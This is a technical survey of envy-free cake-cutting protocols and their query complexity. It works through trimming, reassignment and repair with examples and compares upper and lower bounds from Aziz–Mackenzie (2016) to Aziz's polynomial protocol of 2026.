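Ada cuts the cake into thirds, which are worth the same to her. Ben and Cleo both like the last third best, so giving each player a whole third would leave Ben or Cleo envious.

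**Trimming with witness ties.** Ada gets the first third, Ben the second and Cleo the right-hand half of the last. The left-hand half becomes the residue:

| | Ada's piece | Ben's piece | Cleo's piece | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |

Ben values Cleo's piece exactly as much as his own, so he would have envied her if she had received any more of the last third. This makes him the witness for that trim. Every trimmed piece must have such a witness. The witness may also hold a trimmed piece, which then has its own witness, but the chain always ends at a piece that nobody has trimmed. Without this requirement, the protocol could avoid envy by trimming every piece down to nothing.

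This step uses every player's value for every piece at several possible lengths. The cutter always gets exactly 1/n of what she cut, by her own measure. Her advantages over the other players add up to her value for the residue, so at least one advantage is 1/(n−1) of that value or more. Ada has no advantage over Ben and an advantage of 1/2 over Cleo.

**The test for a dominated group.** The protocol checks whether each player's advantage over each other player is at least her value of the residue. Ada's advantage of 1/2 over Cleo equals her value of the residue, so she dominates Cleo. Ben's largest advantage is 1, over Ada, but he values the residue at 2. Cleo's largest is 3/2, also over Ada, but she values the residue at 5/2. So neither Ben nor Cleo dominates anyone. Cleo can't have the rest of the cake, because Ben doesn't dominate her.

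To find larger groups, the protocol draws an arrow from each player to everyone she does not dominate. If no arrow enters some group from outside, everyone outside dominates everyone inside. The members then divide the residue among themselves, and the others answer no more questions. If every player can be reached from every other by following arrows, no such group exists and the round continues. The test uses all n(n−1) comparisons of shares, which are already in the protocol's records.

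**Reassignment.** The next step is to find a player with an advantage over someone they do not yet dominate. Ben has an advantage of 1 over Ada that meets this condition, so nobody has to exchange anything in this example. Ada's advantage over Cleo does not qualify because Ada already dominates Cleo.

Sometimes an exchange is necessary. Suppose that in a later round Ada already dominates Cleo but not Ben, and the thirds of the residue are worth 1 each to Ada, and 1, 1 and 4 to both Ben and Cleo. Trimming gives Ada and Ben a whole third each and Cleo a quarter of the last third. All three new pieces are worth 1 to Ben and to Cleo, but Cleo's is worth only 1/4 to Ada. Ada again gains an advantage only over Cleo.

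If Ben and Cleo swap their new pieces, neither loses anything, and Ada's advantage of 3/4 is now over Ben. The protocol moves only the pieces it has just handed out, so Ben and Cleo keep their old bundles, and Ada still dominates Cleo because of what she and Cleo already held.

In harder cases the exchange passes through several players, each of whom may lose a little by taking the next player's new piece. The protocol has to find an exchange in which the advantage gained is much larger than these losses. It compares how much each player would lose by taking the trimmed piece that gave the cutter her advantage. The cutter would lose a lot and the piece's holder nothing, so on a chain of arrows from the cutter to the holder, some player who would lose a lot is followed by one who would lose very little by comparison. The second takes the trimmed piece, and the first gains an advantage over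 someone she did not dominate. The protocol finds the chain using each player's values of the others' new pieces.

Reassignment can leave a little envy. To remove it, the protocol adds some of the residue to the front of every bundle as a buffer, then trims the buffer. Trimming the envied bundle itself would also remove the envy, but it would put allocated cake back into the residue and might undo earlier dominations.

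Aziz illustrates this with three bundles and a residue worth 72 to every player:

| | Ada's bundle | Ben's bundle | Cleo's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Cleo envies Ben by 1, and nobody else envies anybody. The protocol cuts the residue into three large shares worth 20 each and six buffers worth 2 each. Every bundle gets a large share behind it and two buffers in front. This adds 24 to each bundle, so Cleo now values her own at 28 and Ben's at 29. A second round of trimming removes half a buffer from the front of Ben's bundle, reducing it to 28. All three original bundles are intact, and the residue has fallen from 72 to 1.

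Players usually won't agree exactly on the value of the new shares and buffers, so the protocol has to cut pieces that all of them value almost equally. This again requires every player to value cake that others will receive. After trimming, some players may hold each other's bundles, but each player values her final bundle at least as much as any other.

With n players there are n−1 buffers in front of each bundle, which is always enough to keep trimming from reaching the bundle itself. Consider three players, and suppose that trimming had cut through both buffers of one bundle and into the bundle behind them. At least one other bundle would have kept both of its buffers, since trimming always leaves one piece whole. The third bundle may have kept one whole buffer or none, but either way there would be a gap at least one buffer wide between the heavily trimmed bundles and the lightly trimmed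 ones. A whole buffer is worth more than any envy the repair has to remove, so the players who brought the bundles above the gap would strictly prefer those to anything below it, and none of them could serve as a witness for the trims below. But witness ties have to lead from those trims back to a whole piece, which is above the gap. So trimming can't have reached the bundle behind the buffers.

After repair, the residue is small enough that the advantage found during reassignment becomes a domination. Earlier dominations survive too. If Ada dominated Ben and somebody else now holds his old bundle, she dominates the new holder. Each round that reaches repair therefore adds at least one domination, so there can be at most n(n−1) such rounds, one for each ordered pair of different players. In the example with the thirds, one repair makes Ben dominate Ada, and Cleo dominate both of them. Ada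 is then a dominated group of one, so after another call to Core she can have everything that is left.

### Finding the right trims

The difficult part of each round is deciding who should get which piece, because the number of possible assignments grows quickly with the number of players. Three pieces can go to three players in 6 ways, and ten pieces to ten players in 3,628,800. Once the assignment is settled, working out the trims is fairly easy.

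The protocol in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) tries each order of the players with each order of the pieces, and stops if the result is free of envy. In each trial, the first player gets the first piece whole, and the protocol trims each later player's piece just enough that no earlier player envies it.

In one attempt with the thirds from Aziz's example, Ada, Ben and Cleo receive the thirds in that order, from left to right. Ben trims Cleo's third to half, and nobody envies anyone. In another attempt, Cleo comes before Ben and receives the middle third, worth 2 to her. She trims Ben's piece, the last third, to two fifths, which is also worth 2 to her but only 8/5 to Ben. He values her third at 2 and envies her, so the attempt fails. Psomas proves that at least one attempt always succeeds, but every attempt may require asking the players new questions.

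Aziz's method examines all the assignments at once and uses the same answers for many of them. Suppose first that it knew the right assignment. It would start with an unlimited estimate of what each player's piece will be worth to her, and then repeat two operations:

1. Shorten each piece until no player values it above the current estimate for that player.
2. Lower the estimate for the player assigned to each piece to her value of what is left.

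With the right assignment, the estimates settle at the true values, meaning those the players have when every trim has a witness.

Suppose only Ben and Cleo are dividing the first and last thirds of the same cake. These are worth 1 and 4 to Ben, and 1 and 5 to Cleo. If Ben is assigned the first third, Cleo's piece is trimmed to the last quarter of the other third, which is also worth 1 to Ben. Its value to Cleo falls from 5 to 5/4. The pieces don't change after that, and the division is envy-free.

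If Cleo is assigned the first third instead, her estimate is 1, which she reaches on the last fifth of the other piece. Ben's estimate falls to 4/5. That shortens Cleo's piece and lowers her estimate to 4/5, which shortens Ben's piece again. This assignment is wrong, and its estimates keep falling towards zero, below the true values of 1 and 5/4.

With more players, a wrong assignment may produce estimates above or below the true values, but a right one never produces an estimate below them. Aziz also proves that after enough repetitions, at least five eighths of the assignments still under consideration have estimates at or below the true value for every player, so the median estimate for each player can't exceed the true value.

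The protocol next asks each player to mark, on every piece, the length she values at her median estimate. These marks show whether the pieces can go to the players with all the necessary witness ties. If they can, the medians are the true values and the search is over. If not, the test identifies a player whose median is too low. Every assignment that puts her value at or below that median must be wrong, and that is at least half of them. The protocol discards these and starts again with the rest. With ten players, it needs at most 22 passes to deal with all 3,628,800 assignments.

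Halving the list would save little if every assignment still needed its own questions. The protocol therefore rounds each estimate up to one of a limited number of shared values and asks the players only about those values. Every assignment uses the same table of answers, whose size depends on the number of players, not on how many assignments remain. Rounding up may make an estimate less precise, but it can't push a right assignment's estimates below the true values.

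In the version Aziz describes, the number of queries is polynomial in n, but the amount of computation grows at least as fast as n! because a computer still has to update the estimates for every assignment.

### Psomas's simpler version

Psomas's protocol, published a month before Aziz's, uses an exponential number of queries, but its description and proof fit in a few pages. Psomas wanted a protocol that could be taught in about one lecture, and writes that few people in the field understand the 2016 solution. Language models drafted all the proofs. Psomas checked them line by line and rejected some faster protocols as too complicated. Aziz also worked extensively with language models, and published a version of the main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

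Aziz takes the sequence of trimming, reassignment and repair from Psomas, and the two protocols use the players' valuations of one another's shares in much the same way. Apart from the search for the right trims, they differ mainly in how they repair envy. Psomas cuts the residue into many small cells. For n−1 rounds, the players take turns picking their favourite available cell, and each player's cells go in front of her own bundle as buffers.

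With this picking order, the players don't need to value the buffers almost equally. When Ada makes her first pick, the cell that Ben will pick in the second round is still available, so she values her first cell at least as much as his second. In the same way, she values her second at least as much as his third. Only his first cell may be worth more to her than any of her own, and one extra buffer on her side makes up for that. The same principle protected Cleo in Selfridge–Conway when she took Z and left the other two pieces.

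The cells use up only a small part of the residue, so repair alone doesn't turn the new advantage into domination. Psomas then calls Core repeatedly, with the player who has the advantage as the cutter. Each call gives her exactly 1/n of the remaining residue by her own measure, until the rest is worth no more to her than her advantage. Aziz's repair doesn't need these calls because it hands out nearly all the residue at once, but it does need large shares that all the players value almost equally. To make them, it repeatedly cuts the cells that are still split between shares, each time at a weighted median of the points where the players think the cell divides in half.

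## How many questions it takes to compare shares

Aziz's protocol removes all envy with a polynomial number of queries. To judge that number, one needs to know how many queries weaker guarantees require and the fewest any envy-free protocol could use. Researchers usually give query counts only up to a constant factor, so "order n²" means a constant times n². Logarithms here are to base 2.

### Proportional shares take order n log n queries

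Even and Paz's divide-and-conquer protocol needs at most 58 queries for ten players. All ten mark the halfway point of the cake and then value the side they end up on, which takes 20 queries. The two groups of five do the same with their own sides, for another 20. The players are now in groups of two and three, and each makes one more mark, for 10 queries. This finishes the groups of two and splits each group of three into a single player and a pair. The two pairs use the last 8 queries. With n players, each answers at most two queries per round over about log n rounds, so the total is of order n log n.

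*Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake* (Edmonds and Pruhs, 2011) proves that no deterministic protocol can do better than this order, even if shares may consist of many intervals. In the proof, a piece is thin if its length is at most 2/n, and rich for a player if it is worth at least 1/n to that player (or a fixed fraction of that, since the result also covers approximate fairness). At least half the players must get thin pieces, because otherwise the total length of the pieces would exceed 1. The protocol therefore has to find a piece that is both thin and rich for each of at least n/2 players.

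In the proof, an opponent answers for the players and makes up their measures along the way, without contradicting earlier answers. For each player, the opponent divides the cake into thirds, one worth 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, then divides every third in the same proportions, and so on down to strips of length 2/n. A strip is rich only if it lay in the valuable third in roughly two fifths of these divisions. Each query reveals at most two such divisions on the way down to any one strip, and the number of divisions grows with log n. So at least n/2 players must each answer on the order of log n queries.

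This argument concerns only a player and her own piece. It also requires a deterministic protocol, since a random interval of length 1/n has at least an even chance of being thin and approximately rich. Edmonds and Pruhs left open how many queries a randomized protocol needs for exact proportionality.

### Procaccia's lower bound for envy-freeness

*Thou Shalt Covet Thy Neighbor's Cake* (Procaccia, 2009) proved that envy-freeness requires at least order n² queries for n players. This was the first proof that envy-freeness requires more queries than proportionality.

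Here the imaginary opponent follows a simpler plan and answers as if every interval were worth its length. Suppose the protocol asks Ada what the left half of the cake is worth, and she answers 1/2. It then asks her where to cut, starting from 1/3, to reach a value of 1/2, and she answers 5/6. The opponent also volunteers the value of the cake to the left of 1/3, which can only help the protocol. The protocol now knows Ada's values for four intervals: 0 to 1/3, 1/3 to 1/2, 1/2 to 5/6, and 5/6 to 1. Procaccia calls these her active intervals. Her answers don't determine how the value is spread within each one, so all the value between 1/2 and 5/6 might lie in a very small part of that interval.

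Suppose the protocol now gives Ada the stretch from 0.3 to 0.6. The only active interval wholly inside it runs from 1/3 to 1/2, so her share may be worth as little as 1/6 to her. The interval from 1/2 to 5/6 is worth 1/3 to her, and all of that value may lie beyond 0.6, in one other player's share. Ada would then envy that player. To rule this out, the active intervals wholly inside her share must together be worth at least as much to her as any single active interval elsewhere.

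The rest of the proof is counting:

1. A query has two endpoints, so it adds at most two active intervals for the player who answers it.
2. A player who has answered at most n/4 − 1 queries has fewer than n/2 active intervals, so at least one is longer than 2/n.
3. That interval is worth more than 2/n to her, so her share must be too. Since values equal lengths, her share must be longer than 2/n.
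4. Fewer than half the players can have shares that long. At least n/2 players must therefore answer about n/4 queries each, which makes n²/8.

With a thousand players this is 125,000 queries, while n log n is about 10,000. The difference comes from the cake that Ada doesn't get. A proportional protocol doesn't have to ask her for detailed values over a long stretch of it, but an envy-free one does, because she may envy whoever gets the part she likes.

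Procaccia thought the true figure was probably higher than n². The proof treats each player separately, and Procaccia suggested that considering several players' shares together might raise the bound.

### Where the cost jumps

Mehra and Psomas looked for the point between proportionality and envy-freeness at which the cost rises. They defined two series of fairness conditions, both of which limit what a player thinks a group's outsiders have. Take any group S of at most k players and any member i of it. The first condition, CHB-k ("complement harmonically bounded"), requires that the shares outside the group are together worth no more to i than

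(n − |S|) / (n − |S| + 1),

where |S| is the size of the group. Every envy-free division meets this limit, because i's own share is then worth at least as much to her as each of the n − |S| outside shares. The second condition, CLB-k ("complement linearly bounded"), has the stricter limit (n − |S|)/n, which is what the outsiders would have if i valued every share at 1/n. For k = 1 both conditions are the same as proportionality.

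With four players, take two divisions described earlier. In the worst case for Lindner and Rothe's lemma, Ada values her own share at 4/16, Ben's at 2/16, and Cleo's and Dan's at 5/16 each. In the circle, she values her own share at 1/4, Ben's at 3/4 and the other two at nothing. The last two columns give the most that outsiders can have, in Ada's view, for any group of that size that includes her:

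| Group size | CHB limit | CLB limit | Lemma's worst case | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 3/4 |

The circle fails both conditions once they cover groups of two. The lemma's worst case satisfies every CHB condition but fails CLB-2. The same is true for any larger number of players, so a division can satisfy CHB-n, the strongest condition in its series, and still have only n envy-free relations. CHB-n does limit the size of the envy, because no player can value another's share at more than 1/2. With ten players, a player can therefore think another's share is at most five times as valuable as her own, whereas proportionality alone allows nine times.

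Even CHB-2 takes at least n(n−1)/2 queries. Mehra and Psomas use Procaccia's opponent and active intervals, but they count pairs of players. Each player's share must contain active intervals worth at least 1/n in total, or it might not be proportional. Because values equal lengths and the cake has length 1, every share must be exactly 1/n long and worth exactly 1/n to its owner. CHB-2 then requires Ada to value her share and Ben's together at 1/(n−1) or more, so she must value Ben's alone at 1/(n(n−1)) or more, which is 1/90 of the cake when there are ten players.

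This is a very weak requirement, but the protocol can't guarantee it unless at least one of Ada's active intervals lies inside Ben's share. The same holds for every ordered pair of players, so each player needs at least n active intervals. A player starts with one and gains at most two per query, so she must answer at least (n−1)/2 queries. For ten players the total is at least 45, or 50 after rounding each player's count up to a whole number. Every envy-free division satisfies CHB-2, so the bound also applies to envy-freeness, and it is about four times Procaccia's bound. The number of queries therefore rises from order n log n to order n² as soon as a protocol must establish anything about how each player values each other player's share.

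Going from CHB-2 to CHB-n raises the known upper bound on the number of queries to order n⁴. With nine players, Mehra and Psomas's protocol first cuts the cake into twelve pieces that everyone values at between 1/18 and 1/9, which takes nearly all the queries. It keeps nine of them whole and combines the other three into a reserve. Each player marks how much of the reserve she would need, on top of her favourite remaining piece, to reach 1/9. Whoever needs the shortest stretch takes it along with her favourite piece and leaves, and the others repeat this. Everyone ends up with at least 1/9 and values every other share at 1/18 or more, which is enough for CHB-n.

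CLB-2, by contrast, has no bounded protocol for three or more players. Suppose there are four players, and that Ada and Ben have one measure while Cleo and Dan have another. CLB-2 requires Ada's and Cleo's shares together to be worth at least 1/2 by Ada's measure. Ben has the same measure, so his and Dan's shares together must also be worth at least 1/2 by that measure. The two pairs make up the whole cake, so each is worth exactly 1/2. The same argument applies to Cleo and Dan's measure. A CLB-2 protocol would therefore find a piece worth exactly 1/2 by two different measures, which Robertson and Webb showed no bounded protocol can do.

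For four players, CLB-2 also implies envy-freeness. For more players, the first condition in the series that implies it is CLB-k with k equal to n/2, rounded up. So in 2025, envy-freeness lay between a condition that takes at most order n⁴ queries and one that no bounded protocol can meet, and the best known upper bound for envy-freeness was still far above any polynomial.

### From a tower to a polynomial

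The upper bounds are so large because finding the right places to cut takes many queries, not because every player values every piece. Sokolov (2023), in *An Exponential Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for n Agents*, points out that if a protocol makes k cuts, (n−1)k + n value queries are enough to learn every player's value for every stretch between cuts. Each player first values the whole cake. Whenever one player cuts off an interval, the other n−1 value it, and subtraction gives the remaining values. For ten players and 1,000 cuts, this takes 9,010 value queries. Having players value one another's shares therefore multiplies the number of queries by about n at most.

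In 2016, Aziz and Mackenzie proved that their protocol needs at most n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))) queries, a tower of six n's. With ten players, a tower of only three tens is already a number with ten billion and one digits. The protocol needs far fewer queries if it stops early. After at most n³(n²)ⁿ queries, or 10²³ for ten players, it has an envy-free partial division in which everyone has 1/n of the whole cake, though some cake is left over.

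In *Cutting Down the Tower*, Ye and Bai (2026) trace the tower to the number of partial allocations the protocol saves for later exchanges. Creating an advantage for Ada and creating one for Ben may require different reassignments of the same saved allocation. Aziz and Mackenzie avoid such conflicts by saving an enormous number of allocations, which can reach a tower of four n's.

Sokolov kept the general plan but reduced the stock and recounted the cuts needed for one call to Core. The old estimate was of order n^(2n+3), which is 10²³ for ten players. Sokolov's is of order 2.62ⁿ, or about 15,000 for ten players. The whole protocol then takes n^(8n²(1+o(1))) queries, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

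Ye and Bai's protocol of September 2026 saves only polynomially many allocations. If very few of them could help a pair of players, the protocol sets those few aside and handles that pair another way. Every remaining pair then has enough allocations to choose from that each pair can have its own. Core itself still takes exponentially many questions, so the total is n^O(1) · 2ⁿ, meaning 2ⁿ times some fixed power of n.

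Aziz removed that last exponential in November 2026 by using medians to find the trims. Each pass through the possible assignments takes order n⁴ queries, and order n log n passes are enough for one trimming. The protocol needs order n trimmings, for a total of order n⁶ log n queries. This total is for a variant that groups calls with the same cutter, while Aziz's main theorem gives n⁷ log n. The Lean proof covers the main theorem for two or more players and every valid answer to a cut query.

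### What randomness adds

Guillaume Chèze had already proved a polynomial bound that holds with high probability when the players' measures are random. The first polynomial bound for every set of measures came a month before Aziz's, and it limits the average number of queries. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a protocol that picks random points on the cake. It finishes with probability one, and any division it returns is envy-free. Whatever the players' measures, the average number of queries is at most n³⁰ times logarithmic factors. The average amount of computation is also polynomial, unlike in Aziz's protocol.

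In *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) reduced the average number of questions to order n¹² log 2n. Aziz reports that a research note by Mackenzie and Suzuki of 12 November gives n⁵ times logarithmic factors, which is lower than the best deterministic bound.

Randomness can't reduce the number of queries much below n². Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that any protocol that succeeds with probability at least p on every set of measures needs an average of at least n(np−1)/2 queries when all the players value the cake evenly. For p = 1 this is n(n−1)/2, the same as Mehra and Psomas's bound. For ten players and p = 1/2, the bound is 20 queries.

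To see why, suppose everyone values the cake evenly except one randomly chosen player, who places a little extra value on a narrow bump. The bump lies in a stretch just over 1/n long, and she values the rest of that stretch slightly less to compensate. A query can reveal the bump only if it goes to her (probability 1/n) and one of its two endpoints falls in the stretch (probability about 2/n), so each query has a chance of about 2/n² of revealing it. If no query reveals the bump, the protocol gives everyone an equal length of cake, and she envies whoever has the bump, unless she has it herself.

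### Cases with no bound at all

All these upper bounds assume that no piece has negative value. If every piece is a burden, as with chores, Aziz obtains a bound of order n⁷ log n. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that no bound depending only on n exists for three or more players if parts of the cake can have positive value for one player and negative value for another. This holds even for randomized protocols that may sometimes fail and need only come within a fixed factor of envy-freeness. The difficulty is that large positive and negative values can cancel out in the answers.

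Requiring every share to be a single interval creates a different obstacle. Divide-and-conquer meets this requirement and still takes only order n log n queries. An envy-free division into single intervals always exists, but Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-Free Cake Divisions Cannot be Found by Finite Protocols*, proved that no finite protocol can guarantee to find one for three or more players, even if the number of queries may depend on the players' measures. The protocols of 2016 and 2026 do not contradict this because their shares may consist of many pieces.

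Giving each player a single interval becomes feasible again if a player may envy another by up to some small amount ε. Brânzei and Nisan's method then takes on the order of n/ε queries, and n/ε is 10,000 for ten players and a tolerance of a thousandth of the cake. Far fewer queries are enough for small numbers of players. Mackenzie (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, shows that with five players the number of queries need only grow like a power of log(1/ε), as Hollender and Rubinstein had shown for four. After Mackenzie's paper, six is the only number of players for which it is unknown whether such slow growth is possible.

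### The bounds side by side

The first table compares the guarantees. It sets every unstated constant to 1 and leaves out unstated logarithmic factors, so the figures for ten players show only the rough scale.

| Guarantee | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower, n = 10 | Upper, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, deterministic | order n log n | order n log n | 33 | 33 |
| CHB-2 up to CHB-n | n(n−1)/2 | order n⁴ | 45 | 10,000 |
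| Envy-free, deterministic | n(n−1)/2 | order n⁶ log n | 45 | 3.3 million |
| Envy-free, randomized (average) | n(n−1)/2 | n⁵ × logarithms | 45 | 100,000 |
| CLB-2, three or more players | no bounded protocol | none | – | – |
| Envy-free single intervals, three or more players | no finite protocol | none | – | – |

The second gives the successive upper bounds for envy-freeness:

| Protocol | Queries | n = 10 |
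|---|---|---|
| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | tower of six n's | a tower of six tens |
| Sokolov, 2023 | n^(8n²(1+o(1))) | about 10⁸⁰⁰ |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | n^O(1) · 2ⁿ | 1,024 times an unstated power of 10 |
| Psomas, October 2026 | 2 · 32ⁿ · n⁷ · (n!)² | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026, average | n³⁰ × logarithms | 10³⁰ |
| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026, average | order n¹² log 2n | 4 × 10¹² |
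| Aziz, November 2026 | order n⁶ log n | 3.3 million |

The constants can matter more than the formulas. The bound Psomas states in full comes to 3 × 10³⁵ for ten players. The usual shorthand for it is 2^O(n log n), which would give only 10 billion if the hidden constant were 1. Lower bounds can mislead in the same way. Edmonds and Pruhs's argument for proportionality, with its constants written out, gives a lower bound of less than one query per player when there are 18 players.

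For small groups, protocols designed for a particular number of players use far fewer queries than the general formulas suggest. Amanatidis and colleagues put the number of queries for three players at fewer than 15. The first bounded protocol for four players took close to 600, and theirs reduces this by a factor of 3.4, to roughly 180. By comparison, n⁶ log n is 8,192 for four players, before any constant factor.

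### The case for settling for less

When Lindner and Rothe proposed counting envy-free relations, they wrote that bounded envy-free protocols seemed "out of reach". Aziz and Mackenzie later found one, but its bound was too large for the protocol to be practical. Now that a polynomial bound is known, the choice between partial and complete freedom from envy depends mainly on how many questions the players can be asked.

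Last Diminisher and divide-and-conquer guarantee partial freedom from envy with about one or two queries per envy-free relation. If the players in Last Diminisher mark their pieces simultaneously instead of trimming in turn, ten players need 56 queries, and the protocol guarantees 47 of the 90 envy-free relations. Letting each player leave with an equal share of what remains raises the number of guaranteed relations to 54 and the number of queries to 98. With a thousand players, divide-and-conquer guarantees 9,976 relations with at most 20,000 queries, and Last Diminisher guarantees 499,502 with 500,501.

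Every upper bound proved so far for securing all the relations is far higher. Ten people can answer 56 questions in an afternoon, at five or six each. Aziz's formula, even with a constant of 1, allows for about 330,000 questions each in the worst case. It is not known how many of these are necessary, because the best lower bound does not rule out an envy-free protocol that takes only 50 queries for ten players, fewer than Last Diminisher.

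## Protocols that need fewer comparisons

A protocol can avoid much of the work of envy-freeness by requiring less. It can question all but one player, ignore comparisons between strangers, or collect everyone's answers in a single round. It can also keep the players from seeing one another's shares, so that each can judge only her own.

### One player who answers no questions

In cut-and-choose, Ben doesn't have to say anything before Ada cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi (2018), in *Fair Division with a Secretive Agent*, study the same arrangement for more players. All but one of the n players answer questions, and the protocol then cuts the cake into n shares. The silent player takes whichever share she likes, and whatever she takes, the others must be able to divide the remaining shares without envy.

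Take the cake with a chocolate, a cherry and a plain third. Ada values the thirds at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, Ben at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and Cleo is silent. Cuts at 2/7 and 5/7 give these values:

| | Left (0 to 2/7) | Middle (2/7 to 5/7) | Right (5/7 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Ben | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

If Cleo takes the left share, Ada gets the middle and Ben the right. If Cleo takes the middle, Ada gets the left and Ben the right. If Cleo takes the right, Ada gets the left and Ben the middle. Ada and Ben always get a share they like as much as any other, so they envy nobody. Cleo envies nobody either, because she chose first. She compares the shares by choosing one and never has to report how much she values any of them, and her tastes don't have to be additive.

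For any number of players, such a division works exactly when every group of k questioned players has at least k+1 different favourite shares between them. With three players, Ada and Ben must each have a tie for first place, and their favourites must together cover all three shares. Because Cleo is not questioned, this requirement is stricter for Ada and Ben than in an ordinary envy-free division, where one favourite each would be enough.

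Megumi Asada and colleagues proved in 2018 that a suitable division into single intervals exists for any number of players, under mild assumptions about their preferences. However, Chèze (2018) notes in *How to share a cake with a secret agent* that Stromquist's theorem rules out a finite protocol for finding such a division.

Allowing shares made of many pieces doesn't help, even with three players. Ada and Ben each need an exact tie between two shares. If Ada's answer fixed the position of the last cut the protocol makes that ends up separating two different shares, the protocol had no control over what the cake to the left of that cut is worth to Ben. Only finitely many values would give him a tie, and his answer can always be a different one. If Ben's answer fixed the position, Ada's tie fails in the same way.

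The first stage of Selfridge–Conway avoids this by leaving some cake undivided. After Ben's trim, Ada's favourites are the two untrimmed pieces, and Ben's are the trimmed piece and the one that ties with it. Cleo can then take any of the three without having answered a question. But if she leaves the trimmed piece, she has to answer questions later, because she must cut the trimmings into parts she values equally.

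A protocol can achieve approximate envy-freeness even with a silent player. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cut the cake into pieces worth at most ε to each questioned player, then allocate the pieces as if they were indivisible goods. If the allocation is envy-free up to one item, no player's envy exceeds ε. The number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

Exact proportionality is also possible, and Chèze shows that it still takes only order n log n queries. With the same three players, the protocol needs four:

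1. Ada and Ben each mark the point where the cake to the left is worth 1/3. Ada marks 2/9 and Ben marks 1/2. The first cut goes at Ada's mark, because it is further left.
2. Ben values the piece to the left of the cut at 1/9, so the rest is worth 8/9 to him. He cuts the rest into two equal parts, at 19/27.

If Cleo takes either of the parts Ben made, Ada gets the leftmost piece, worth 1/3 to her, and Ben gets his other part, worth 4/9 to him. If Cleo takes the leftmost piece, Ada chooses between Ben's two parts. They are together worth 2/3 to her, so the better one is worth at least 1/3. However, the protocol can leave Ada envying Cleo. If Cleo values the cake evenly, she takes the middle piece, which Ada values at 14/27, more than the 1/3 she gets herself.

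With four players, the three who answer mark the halfway point, and the cut goes at the middle mark. Suppose Ada's mark is on the left, Ben's in the middle and Dan's on the right. Ada halves the left side and Dan halves the right. If Cleo takes a piece on the left, Ada takes the other one there, Ben chooses between the two on the right, and Dan gets the last. If Cleo takes a piece on the right, Ben chooses on the left instead. Ben can choose from either side because each is worth half the cake to him.

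A protocol that leaves two players unquestioned cannot guarantee even proportionality, because both may place all their value on the same share, and only one of them can have it.

A protocol can also divide a piece before it is known which player will leave. Suppose three players each mark the point that they think halves the piece's value, and the cut goes at the middle mark. At least two players then like the left part at least as much as the right, and at least two like the right part at least as much as the left. Whichever player leaves, the other two can share the parts without envy. Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*, use this to find nearly envy-free divisions in which each player gets a single interval. Their protocol for three players adjusts the size of an extra piece until nobody strictly prefers it and somebody likes it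 as much as her favourite of the two parts. She takes the extra piece, and the other players share the two parts. A more elaborate version for five players takes order log³(1/ε) queries.

### Comparing shares only with neighbours

In *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016) still question every player but leave out comparisons between some pairs. A network determines whose shares each player compares with her own. A division is locally envy-free if no player envies anyone she compares herself with.

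On some networks, one player can do all the cutting. Ada cuts the cake into n pieces that she values equally, the others choose one each in a fixed order, and she takes the last. She envies nobody, and none of the others envies Ada or anyone who chose later. The protocol therefore prevents envy if each of the others compares herself only with Ada and people further down the order.

For ten players, the single-cutter protocol takes 63 queries and secures 54 of the 90 envy-free relations. Last Diminisher also secures 54, if each player who leaves takes an equal share of what remains, but it needs 98 queries. The single-cutter protocol also lets its designer decide in advance which 54 relations will hold. However, it does not guarantee proportionality. If Dan chooses last among the others and cares only about the piece Ben took, his own share may be worth nothing to him.

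Abebe and colleagues prove that a single cutter can't do more than this if she makes all the cuts at the start, knowing only her own measure. Suppose Ben and Cleo compare themselves with each other. After Ada cuts, they may both value one piece at 2/3 of the cake, the next at 2/9, the next at 2/27 and so on, so that each piece is worth more than all the later ones together. If Ben gets the most valuable piece that either of them receives, Cleo envies him, and vice versa. The same happens in any longer cycle of comparisons that doesn't pass through Ada. Three players who all compare themselves with one another therefore need a second person to cut, as Ben does in Selfridge–Conway.

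If all comparisons are mutual, the single cutter can serve only a star, in which everyone compares herself with the cutter and nobody else. Bei, Qiao and Zhang (2017), in *Networked Fairness in Cake Cutting*, go further with a moving-knife procedure for trees, which are connected networks without loops. If Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan stand in a line and compare themselves only with the people next to them, it runs as follows:

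1. Ada cuts the cake into quarters. Ben takes his three favourites on behalf of himself, Cleo and Dan, and Ada keeps the fourth.
2. Ada and Ben divide those three quarters into three parts that both of them value equally. Cleo takes two parts for herself and Dan, and Ben keeps the third.
3. Ben and Cleo divide her two parts into two new ones that both value equally. Dan takes one and Cleo keeps the other.

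To Ben, his three quarters are worth at least three times Ada's, so he doesn't envy her. Ada doesn't envy Ben, because each of the three parts is worth a quarter of the cake to her. The same reasoning applies to each later pair. But dividing cake into parts that two players both value equally requires moving knives, because no bounded number of queries can do it.

*A Discrete and Bounded Locally Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol on Trees* (Ghalme, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a protocol that uses queries instead of knives. It takes n^O(n) queries on any tree, with long lines as the hardest case, and order n⁴ log n if everybody is within two steps of one central player. An envy-free division is locally envy-free on any network, so Aziz's bound of order n⁶ log n now applies to every network. That bound is lower than the n^O(n) bound for general trees, but higher than the bounds for stars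 and for trees of depth two.

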